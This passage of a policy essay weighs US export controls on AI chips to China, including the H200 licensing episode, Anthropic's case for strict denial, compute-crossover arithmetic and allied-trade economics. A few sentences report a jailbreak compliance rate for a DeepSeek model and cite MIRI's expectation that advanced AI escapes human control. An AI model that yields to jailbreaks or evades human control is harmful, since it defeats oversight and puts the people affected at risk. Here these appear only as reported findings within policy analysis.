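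The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) replied that Ginn was treating a dictatorship like an ordinary customer. Beijing can order companies to change suppliers even when the change is bad for them. CNAS expected Beijing to buy Nvidia chips only while telling domestic companies to abandon American technology as soon as possible. In Ginn's defence, switching forces engineers to rewrite working software and delays models, so a government worried about falling behind might keep postponing the order.

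Chinese dependence on American chips is useful to Washington partly because Washington could cut off the supply in a crisis. But Chinese buyers know this, and Washington has already withheld chips from them several times. Each new restriction gives them another reason to avoid relying on American suppliers, whether or not Beijing tells them to.

Advocates of selling also warn that cutting off Chinese buyers helps create rivals to American suppliers. ITIF argues that the controls have given Chinese companies both a stronger incentive to replace those suppliers and a bigger market in which to do it. The bigger market may matter more. A government can pay for a chip factory, but a new chip also needs demanding customers who find its faults and write software for it. ByteDance and Alibaba had little reason to do that for Huawei while they could buy from Nvidia.

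Beijing, however, was trying to replace foreign chips well before the broad controls of 2022. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), found that reopening H200 sales did not appear to be changing that effort. If the state will back Chinese chipmakers anyway, a ban adds less to their incentives than ITIF supposes. They are also short of advanced machines and memory, and having more customers would not fix that shortage.

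Supporters of sales reply that a leaky ban could still produce the worst result for the United States, with Chinese developers getting smuggled Nvidia chips while Huawei gets a protected market. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that leakage makes the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated. It predicts that smuggling will persist because so many intermediaries are willing to break the rules for profit.

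The case for selling chips to China depends heavily on timing, because a chip sold today helps a Chinese developer immediately, whereas any benefit from Chinese dependence on American chips builds up over years. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that strict controls needlessly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market unless AI far beyond human ability is close, and it judged that AI progress had reached a plateau. Progress in 2026 has been far too fast for that judgement to stand. By the paper's own reasoning, the case for selling is now weaker than it looked when Trump approved H200 sales to China.

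### Officials, lobbyists and the spread of controls

Free traders rely more on the record of American officials than on predictions about China. BIS twice restricted chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within its limits, the H800 and the H20. ITIF complains that Washington was penalising Nvidia "for designing products that comply with the rules". The control on AI model weights was based on the amount of training, but Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that a large amount of training does not in itself make a model intelligent or risky.

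Supporters of controls would answer that a badly drawn threshold is a reason to draw a better one, as BIS did in October 2023. Wrongly allowing an export is also harder to correct than wrongly blocking one, since a government can license a chip later but cannot recall one already exported. Free traders reply that better drafting does not remove the pressure on the people who write the rules, above all from companies with billions of dollars at stake.

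That reply is awkward for the commercial camp. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and CNAS blames his lobbying for the earlier reversal on the H20. The Washington Times' *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China American chips* welcomes Huang's presence on Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. Free traders may like the result, but this is a clear case of a company using its access to the president to change a rule in its favour.

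Free traders also argue that controls multiply once begun. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, promised a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares the controls with the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, describes how the first Trump administration restricted individual firms such as Huawei, Biden expanded the controls dramatically, and the second Trump administration at first seemed to be expanding them further. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed about 150 countries under what John Villasenor, also in Reason, called a "byzantine and problematic set of limits".

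Trump also loosened some controls by abandoning the Diffusion Rule, suspending the Affiliates Rule and reopening H200 sales. When BIS did add controls, it was usually closing a gap that somebody had used, so its defenders regard the additions as repairs rather than the creep that free traders describe. But if, as this defence implies, a control on chips works only once the government also controls chipmaking machines, memory, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing, then anyone judging the first control should have counted the cost of the others.

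### The H200 offer

The H200 was the first serious test of the dependence argument. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and Sullivan told *The New York Times*, "This decision is nuts." BIS's rule allowing case-by-case review took effect on 15 January 2026. Its performance limits seem to have been set to allow two products, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a total processing performance of about 20,900, just under the limit of 21,000.

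Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, describe a long list of conditions that applicants had to meet:

- The total processing performance sent to China and Macau under a licence could not exceed half of what the exporter had shipped to American customers in the same model of chip. A company that had sold a million units at home could therefore export 500,000.
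- Exports could not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity needed for American customers.
- Military and intelligence users could not have the chips or use them remotely, and the Chinese recipient needed procedures to check its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, or a representative sample, before export.

The testing requirement also helped the government collect its 25 percent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the tariff applied when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. A direct charge on exports would have been legally risky because the US Constitution forbids export taxes. Chips shipped to China directly from Taiwan still faced a presumption of denial.

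Critics thought the conditions would do little. The Council on Foreign Relations called the policy "strategically incoherent and unenforceable", and *The economics of compute export controls* agrees. IST warned that the American government would struggle to check how Chinese companies used the chips after delivery. In the end, Beijing kept most of the chips out of China.

### Beijing's resistance

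Flanagan and colleagues report that Chinese officials told companies they would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. According to The Washington Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in the spring that no sales were final and that Chinese policy was an obstacle. By then the US government had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

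In July, Beijing partly relaxed its restrictions, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips if they explained why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, saw this as an attempt to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) summarises reporting that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips and that Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

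On 14 July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that "very few" of the licensed chips had shipped. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, quotes him calling the quantity "trivial". The first sizeable deliveries came a few weeks later, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of these kept off the mainland and steered buyers towards Hong Kong. Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run them, and by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there.

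On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the previous quarter, but had stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Beijing's resistance is an obvious possible reason, but there are others. Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations that included an affair with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The board had just set up a committee on national security and export controls, and Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) found the new management noticeably more cautious about the Chinese market.

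### Demand without dependence

Chinese companies wanted the chips. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Some of that increase must reflect the worldwide memory shortage. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. They would have been unlikely to do so if Huawei's products were as good and as easy to program. Huang and Sacks were therefore right that Nvidia's hardware and software appealed to individual Chinese companies.

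Supporters of chip sales were much less right about Beijing, which let in H200s mainly for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and tried to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. A government would do this if it wanted to use American chips without coming to depend on them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build up demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. On this evidence, CNAS's objection holds. Chinese officials were willing to import chips to gain time, and IST's warning that the sales would help Chinese AI in the short run without securing a long-run market looks sound.

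Supporters of open markets reasonably answer that the offer came too late. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. A country that has lost access to a product several times will be wary when it is offered again in limited numbers, with a surcharge and under a licence that the next president could revoke. On this account, Beijing refused because of the earlier controls. The H200 episode cannot show whether this is right, because nobody can observe what Beijing would have done if Washington had never restricted the chips. Beijing's earlier plans for self-sufficiency suggest that it would have backed Huawei anyway, though perhaps with less urgency and less help from Chinese internet companies.

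Nvidia sold too few chips to test the other premises. It does not publish the price of an H200, but at $25,000 to $30,000 each, sales of $2.4 billion would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips, some of which may never have left Hong Kong. That is too few to have changed Nvidia's research budget or taken much business from Huawei, and too few to confirm opponents' fears about the sales. Any effect on developers' habits would have taken years to appear, and Nvidia stopped shipping about three months after the first large deliveries.

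## The case for strict denial

Supporters of strict denial thought the H200 offer was a mistake however Beijing responded. They want the United States to keep as much compute from China as it can, which means withholding fairly good chips as well as the best ones.

Washington adopted that aim in September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described the previous policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He announced that it would now seek "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Selling the H200, which is about two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, might have been acceptable under the old policy but conflicts with the new one, because even an older chip adds to China's total. A year after Sullivan's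 announcement, in comments published by CNAS (2023), Emily Kilcrease recalled that the change had at first seemed "aggressive and risky".

### What its supporters want

The most prominent corporate supporter is Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic asks Washington to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese developers' use of foreign data centres and tighten controls on chipmaking machines and their servicing. The company also wants penalties for large-scale "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model.

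The November 2026 rule has since restricted rentals, but other gaps remain. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire points out that US rules do not stop anyone from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. The American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, can therefore buy them without a licence.

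McGuire thinks that by the end of 2026 Congress is likely to pass three measures to strengthen export controls, including the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would write into law, for at least 18 months, the restrictions on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, which are less advanced than its EUV machines. Scissors and Wong (2026) also want legislation. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, they accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes".

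Anthropic has a commercial interest in denial, as Nvidia has in sales. Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, often with cheaper models, and having fewer chips would make them weaker competitors. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's product. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. These interests are a reason to check each step of the argument for denial, though they don't make it wrong.

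### From chips to security

The argument starts from the premise that compute limits what a developer can achieve. Many people doubted this in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the American frontier that had apparently cost little to train. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently.

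Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that efficiency makes chips more valuable. If a new method cuts the cost of a result from $10 million to $5 million, a developer with $10 million will generally spend it all on training a better model. Once the method spreads, developers with more chips gain more from it. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given result was falling by a factor of about four each year.

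That guess gives a rough estimate of how long a shortage of chips delays a developer. If the compute needed for a given result falls fourfold a year for everyone, a developer with one-fifth of its rival's compute reaches that result about 1.2 years later (ln 5 / ln 4). Each doubling of the compute ratio adds six months. The delay would be shorter if the weaker developer's stock of chips were growing.

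Chinese developers seem to be closer than this. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", and blamed distillation and evasion of the controls for keeping it that short. But if distillation helps that much, compute is not the only limit, and withholding chips will achieve less than the conversion implies. Anthropic replies that distillation also takes a good deal of compute.

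The second premise is that China cannot soon make enough chips itself. McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei will produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic cites the same percentage, apparently from the same analysis, so it is not independent evidence. McGuire also calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Nvidia sold far fewer, so the effect of a delivery that large is untested.

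Supporters of denial also tend to think the next few years matter most. Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. He thought the controls could succeed even if DeepSeek had obtained tens of thousands of chips, because smugglers could hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, said powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

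The urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A developer with more compute could run more AI systems as researchers, whose discoveries would widen its lead. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group judges that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may be getting close. The firm sees the main dispute as whether models that can do this would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects.

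Some supporters of tight chip controls do not accept this timetable. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the contest "has no end date" and that the work ahead will take decades. His case for the controls does not depend on a breakthrough by 2028, but he still calls relaxing them a surrender of one of America's most decisive advantages.

Finally, the case for strict denial depends on a lead in AI making the United States safer. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. That is conjecture, but there is better evidence in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in the browser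 that month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing's hackers could have searched for the same flaws before anyone repaired them.

A lead of a few months can therefore help defenders, but it falls far short of lasting military dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) wins the whole contest. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy and security services.

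### Import substitution and the crossover

The main objection to denial is that it speeds up import substitution. Sullivan and Anthropic both reply that Beijing's chip drive predates the controls, and Anthropic adds that money has not made up for the lack of advanced machines. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing the chips would slow self-sufficiency. The executive's company presumably wanted to buy the chips, which gave the executive an interest in saying this.

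These replies show that the controls did not start China's effort, but they may still have strengthened it. Even some supporters of controls say only that they will delay China. Vivek Chilukuri wrote in the CNAS comments that "America cannot stop China from developing or accessing advanced chips", and that the question was how long America could slow China down. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) likewise concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

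A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake in a delay. Suppose that China has 100 units of compute if it can import chips, and that this stock grows by 30 percent a year. If the United States denies it chips, China has only 20 units, but they grow by 70 percent a year because domestic chipmakers get all the customers. After t years it has 100 × 1.3^t units with imports and 20 × 1.7^t without. The two are equal when

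t = ln 5 / ln(1.7 / 1.3) ≈ 6.0 years

at which point China has about 483 units either way. After two years, denial leaves it with 58 units instead of 169. After ten years, denial leaves it with about 4,030 units instead of 1,380, so the policy has backfired badly. The total amount of computing done since the start takes longer to catch up, about 8.2 years, which matters if research builds on earlier research.

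Changing the growth rates moves the crossover a great deal.

| Yearly growth with imports | Yearly growth under denial | Years until the paths meet | Compute under denial after two years, as a share of compute with imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 11.2 | 27% |
| 30% | 70% | 6.0 | 34% |
| 30% | 100% | 3.7 | 47% |
| 50% | 70% | 12.9 | 26% |
| 70% | 70% | never | 20% |

In every row of the table, China has less than half as much compute after two years without imports as it would have had with them. Someone who expects the next two or three years to be decisive can therefore favour denial without knowing the growth rates. But nobody knows those rates, and anyone who expects the contest to last decades, as Sullivan does, would need them to decide whether to favour denial.

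The calculation also assumes that denial makes Chinese production grow faster. Suppose instead that the 100 units consist of 80 imported ones, growing by 30 percent a year, and 20 domestic ones. If the domestic part grows by 70 percent a year whether or not China can import, imports always leave China with more compute. If imports slow domestic growth to 60 percent, China's compute under denial overtakes its compute with imports after about eight and a half years. Sullivan's point that Beijing would have backed its chipmakers anyway therefore matters, because denial can leave China with more compute only if it adds to that effort.

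Rhodium Group estimates the real-world American advantage by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. Strict enforcement, with an end to H200 licences, would raise the advantage from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it would be 17 times if Chinese chip production grew slowly, or 5 times if it grew quickly. Under Rhodium's alternative, a deal for Chinese companies to rent from American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall by 2030 to 5 times with slow Chinese growth or 3 times with fast growth.

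For any given rate of Chinese growth, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in 2030. But if denial causes fast growth and a deal would have kept growth slow, the US advantage in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Denial would still have given the United States a much larger lead in 2027, which is what Amodei cares about most.

Beijing seems to have been willing to give up some compute in the short term for the sake of its chip industry, although access to rented chips abroad made the sacrifice smaller. It refused the H20 and later restricted the more powerful H200 too. This counts against McGuire's claim in December 2025, after Washington had announced the H200 offer, that the H20 refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips.

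### Time for caution, or a faster race

Some supporters of denial also want it for AI safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, in February 2025 that keeping the United States ahead was "in tension" with developing AI carefully. His solution was a large lead. If American developers were two years ahead, they could spend six months making their systems safe and still be in front. In an even race, they would have to fear both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

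By the rough conversion above, doubling the compute gap would add six months to the lead, the same amount of time Amodei wanted to spend. But in May 2026 Anthropic described the lead as "several months", which is much shorter than two years, and a six-month delay might use up all of it. Amodei nevertheless called in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November he followed with principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As Rhodium describes the reasoning, the United States can slow down safely only if China slows down too, so a worry about safety becomes an argument for the strictest possible controls.

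Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American developers stay ahead, but they do not show that American developers become more careful as their lead grows.

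The limited release of Mythos Preview is more relevant, since Anthropic held back a powerful model while American developers were ahead. But that was one company's decision, and chip controls do not restrict its American competitors. Karpf blames the danger on "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for customers and investors. If that race determines how fast they develop AI, a longer lead over China may not make them much more cautious without regulation at home.

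Critics of the race argue the opposite, that trying to stay ahead weakens safeguards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how politicians and companies use competition with China as a reason to drop safety rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban never became law. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the speed gained is worth little because leads do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.

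This is fairly good evidence that talk of a race can weaken regulation, but Abiri is criticizing deregulation, not chip controls, and a government can adopt one without the other. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei calls for tighter chip controls along with mandatory testing of powerful models and government power to block dangerous ones. The second Trump administration opposed AI regulation and reopened H200 sales. Abiri's figures are a bigger problem for the idea of using a lead to make time for safety work, because the gap narrowed while chip controls were in force.

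Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject the race altogether. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects advanced AI to escape human control by default. Comparing several possible futures, they rate a US government race for dominance as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, but low-risk for misuse by terrorists and others. They rate an internationally agreed halt as medium-risk for authoritarian rule and low-risk for the rest. These ratings are their own judgements, and a government project to dominate the world through AI goes well beyond export controls. But Beijing might struggle to tell the two apart when American supporters of the controls talk openly of a "commanding" lead.

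It is also unclear whether denial makes cooperation harder. Sullivan expects greater technological strength to give Washington more leverage in negotiating agreements on AI risks, and Anthropic makes a similar argument. In 2024, two years after the broad chip controls began, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The controls did not prevent this narrow agreement, but there is no sign that they helped produce it. New controls can also provoke retaliation, as shown by China's rare earth restrictions of October 2025, which followed the Affiliates Rule.

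Barnett and Scher's preferred halt would require governments to find and monitor AI chips, which is easier while a few companies supply nearly all of them. If denial leads China to build its own complete supply chain, an agreement to stop would be harder to verify without Beijing's help.

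## The case for combining allied trade, subsidies and narrow controls

Many American policymakers want to trade freely with allies, subsidise a few critical industries at home and control exports of only the technologies that matter most. This approach falls between selling China whatever it will buy and denying it as much compute as possible.

Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, made the best-known case for this combination. Export controls would form "a small yard and high fence" around technology that could tilt the military balance. Public money would go to industries that were essential to both economic growth and national security but in which private companies alone would invest too little. Chips qualified, since the United States made only about 10 percent of the world's supply. Sullivan said the country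 needed its allies to build capacity too, and that it was not trying to make everything itself ("Our objective is not autarky").

Kurt Campbell, a deputy secretary of state under Biden, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, have made the fullest argument for relying on allies. Their *Underestimating China* (2025) calls for "allied scale", meaning that the United States and its partners should pool their capabilities. Doshi argues in *Balancing a Bigger China* that American capacity alone can no longer balance China's. Stanford FSI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*, a report on a talk by Doshi, puts China's industrial capacity at two to three times that of the United States.

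The view also has Republican supporters. In *Rethinking Free Trade*, Ruhl (2026) calls for free trade wherever possible, "particularly with allies", but also wants reliable supplies of microchips, medicines and critical minerals. Ruhl, who served on President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers until February 2026, warns against passing off crude protectionism as national security. That warning could apply to some of the Trump administration's tariffs on allies' goods.

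### Why each part needs the others

If the United States bans sales of a chipmaking machine to China but a Dutch or Japanese company sells a similar one, the American supplier loses the order and the Chinese factory still gets its machine. Allies are more likely to join a ban on a few items than one that closes off much of their largest market, which is one reason to keep the controls narrow.

Subsidies work less well without foreign markets. A government can pay to build a chip factory, but the factory then has to sell enough chips to spread its costs, and American buyers alone may not buy that many. TSMC's plant in Arizona has an advantage because its owner already serves customers worldwide. Allies that subsidise separately may also bid against each other for the same factories. Sullivan said Washington was coordinating its chip incentives with Europe, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and India.

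Open trade alone can leave a rival in control of a chokepoint, because buyers tend to choose the cheapest supplier, whatever country it is in. Ruhl's examples include Russia, which supplied 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2022. The European Commission estimates that higher energy bills cut incomes by about €1,000 per person in 2021–22. When China began requiring export licences for some rare earths in April 2025, the shortage threatened to close car, electronics and defence production lines in the United States and elsewhere. Doshi argues that this pressure forced Washington to retreat on parts of its trade and export control policy.

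### The cost that buyers leave out

Economists usually ask what market failure would justify a subsidy. In *Power and Resilience*, Kooi (2024) answers that companies ignore a *security externality*, the effect of their purchases and investments on how well the country could withstand a conflict.

Suppose 100 American companies each buy a million chips a year. A supplier in a rival country charges $10 a chip and a domestic one charges $12, so each company saves $2 million a year by importing. Each year there is a 4 percent chance that the rival government will cut off the supply, which would cost each importing company $30 million in profit. That is an expected loss of $1.2 million a year. Importing still leaves each company an expected $0.8 million a year better off, so they all import.

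But if the company's production stops, its workers and customers lose another $50 million. That brings the country's total loss to $80 million per company, or an expected $3.2 million a year, which is more than the $2 million a year the company saves. Each company has made a sensible choice for itself, but the 100 companies' choices leave the country $120 million a year worse off.

A subsidy of slightly more than 80 cents per domestic chip would get the companies to switch. If a supplier in a friendly country charged $11.50, a little over 30 cents would be enough. But this would help only if the same conflict did not cut off that supplier too, and a supplier in Taiwan would be at serious risk of being cut off.

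In Kooi's theory, the externality matters even if the cut-off never happens. A government that could inflict a loss of $8 billion on the 100 companies and their workers and customers can demand concessions worth nearly that much for not cutting off the supply. A company that buys at home weakens the threat, but nobody pays it for doing so. Competition makes this worse because, as EPC's *The economics of economic security* points out, a company that spends money on resilience has to compete with others that do not.

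Kooi favours investment subsidies over tariffs for protecting domestic factories, on the principle that a government should pay directly for the capacity it wants. In the theory, trade policy is instead useful for increasing capacity abroad. If the United States imports more chips from South Korea in peacetime, Korean companies will build more factories, which will already exist if a war cuts off Taiwan. Kooi also simulated a collapse of trade between the United States and Taiwan and found that extra American investment would be most valuable in semiconductors. The simulation treats semiconductors as one industry, so it does not show whether a government should fund a plant for AI chips or one for car chips.

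### Power over networks

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can turn economic connections into power. Global networks tend to develop hubs that carry most of the traffic, and a government with authority over a hub can gather information from it or deny others access. The paper tests this idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. TSMC and ASML hold similar positions in the supply of chips. The United States exploited hubs largely unopposed for two decades, but *The Weaponized World Economy* (Farrell and Newman, 2025) warns that other powers now have chokepoints too.

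A hub gives a government much more power if it has almost no competitors. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, stress the difference between controlling 95 percent of an input and controlling 85 percent, since the extra 10 percent can give a target a workable alternative. A standard formula from trade economics shows how large the effect can be. If a buyer loses suppliers that accounted for a share *s* of its spending on an input, its cost of getting equivalent supplies from the others rises by a factor of

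(1 − *s*)^(−1/(σ − 1))

where σ, which must be greater than 1, measures how easily one supplier's product can replace another's. If σ is 3, losing 95 percent of supply multiplies the cost by 4.5, and losing 85 percent multiplies it by 2.6.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much allies add to a control. Among the largest makers of chipmaking equipment, American firms have about 43 percent of sales, and American, Dutch and Japanese firms together have about 90 percent. If Chinese factories bought equipment in those proportions, an American ban would raise their equipment costs by about a third, and a joint ban would roughly triple them. The actual effects would vary by machine, because some machines have close substitutes while ASML's EUV machines have none.

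Using this power encourages other countries to escape it. After Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected it to Chinese ones, which softened the effect of the much harsher financial sanctions of 2022. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton et al., 2026) models how such escapes can spread. A network works better the more countries use it, so each country that leaves makes it less attractive to the rest. The dominant country can gain power by credibly promising to limit its coercion, because others then have less reason to leave.

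This is the best theoretical argument for a small yard, but it requires a promise that others believe. Washington's frequent changes to its chip rules make such a promise hard to believe, and Ruhl points out that any administration can undo its predecessor's policy. Allies may also take precautions. In *Strategic Resilience*, Becko and O'Connor model a small country under pressure from a larger trading partner and find that it should sometimes adopt costly industrial subsidies to avoid having to give in.

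Economists disagree about how a country should prepare for a conflict. In *Strategic (Dis)Integration*, John Sturm Becko and O'Connor (2024) treat peacetime trade as a way to build leverage. If Chinese companies build factories to serve American customers, a later threat to close the American market will hurt them more. They estimate that the best American policy promotes both imports from China and exports to it, especially of consumer goods. But they find that a country should not subsidise its industries in peacetime if it can credibly threaten tariffs in a conflict. These findings support broad trade with China but weaken Kooi's case for subsidies.

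*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) applies similar reasoning to American chip sales to China. The sales earn money, but Chinese companies can use the chips to build AI that other countries might buy instead of American AI, and those countries would then have less to fear from losing American technology. In the model, restricting sales makes sense when the two powers' products are close substitutes, but not otherwise. American and Chinese AI models compete for many of the same users, so this reasoning favours controls on AI chips but not on most other goods.

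Reducing dependence carries a risk even if it succeeds. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) finds that decoupling from China could reduce the concessions the United States must make to keep the peace, but could also make escalation more likely because both sides would have less trade to lose.

### Objections from both sides

Critics doubt that export controls can stay narrow, and the spread of controls under Biden gives them some support. Sullivan wanted narrow controls, but in 2022 he also called for a large lead over China. Almost any chip that adds to China's compute reduces that lead, whether or not it could shift the military balance.

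Defenders can reply that the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule mostly covered the same advanced chips, so it extended controls to more countries but few additional technologies. That distinction would have mattered little to a Polish company facing a national cap on its purchases.

There is also no agreed test of what is "critical". Ruhl asks which goods the United States must make at home and which it can import from allies, but leaves the answer to future research. The answer can depend on a probability that nobody can observe. The chip example above assumes a 4 percent yearly chance of a cut-off. If the chance were below 2.5 percent, importing from the rival would be better for the country as well. A company that wants a subsidy has an incentive to exaggerate that chance.

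Free traders also complain that Sullivan's strategy offered allies too little trade. He described new partnerships on supply chains, tax and labour standards, and argued that traditional trade agreements did not suit current problems. Ed Gresser (2023) of the Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank in Washington, wrote that the approach was so close to economic nationalism that it seemed "at times indifferent" to allies' interests. CSIS's *Trade Policy Still Matters to Renewing U.S. Leadership* called Sullivan's aversion to tariff cuts "surprising". These criticisms seem fair, because the case for combining the three policies depends on allies getting larger markets in return for their help.

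By contrast, Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass argued in a Brookings collection of responses that reducing risky dependencies was not enough and that the United States had to decouple from China. He accused Sullivan of criticising blind faith in markets at home while still trusting them in trade with China.

Both sides suspect that a compromise will produce rules that deny China little but still impose significant costs. Nvidia's H800 reached China legally despite the first broad controls because BIS set a poor threshold, not because the controls covered too few technologies. The case seems to support their suspicion, but controls on a short list of items can still be strict. Keeping them strict is politically difficult, because companies that fail to get a product off the list can still lobby for a higher threshold or an exemption.

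### What belongs inside the fence

Edward Fishman, who directs a centre for geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) that not every dependence is a chokepoint. A government needs a near-monopoly, and cutting off the supply must hurt the target more than the country doing it. Adding Sullivan's military criterion and the need to enforce the rule gives a practical test. An export control makes sense if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

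1. Would the item add substantially to China's military power or its frontier AI?
2. Do the United States and governments willing to cooperate control nearly all of the supply, and would China need years to replace it?
3. Can officials detect and stop most forbidden transfers?
4. Would the control hurt China more than the United States and its allies, after counting lost sales and likely retaliation?

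| Question | HBM | Older-generation chips | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds substantially to China's power | Yes | For some weapons, but little for frontier AI | Yes, if the model is near the frontier |
| Allied control of supply | Yes, with South Korea | No | No |
| Enforceable | Mostly | Poorly | Not after publication |
| Hurts China more | Yes, while memory is scarce | Probably not | Probably not |
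| Result | Control | Do not control | Do not control |

HBM passes fairly easily, although the control needs the South Korean government's cooperation because two of the three main suppliers are South Korean. While memory is scarce, these companies can sell to other customers what they no longer sell to China. Enforcement is less consistent, because every H200 chip that the United States licenses for China contains some of the HBM it otherwise restricts. The answer to the second question could change if China's CXMT began producing good HBM in volume.

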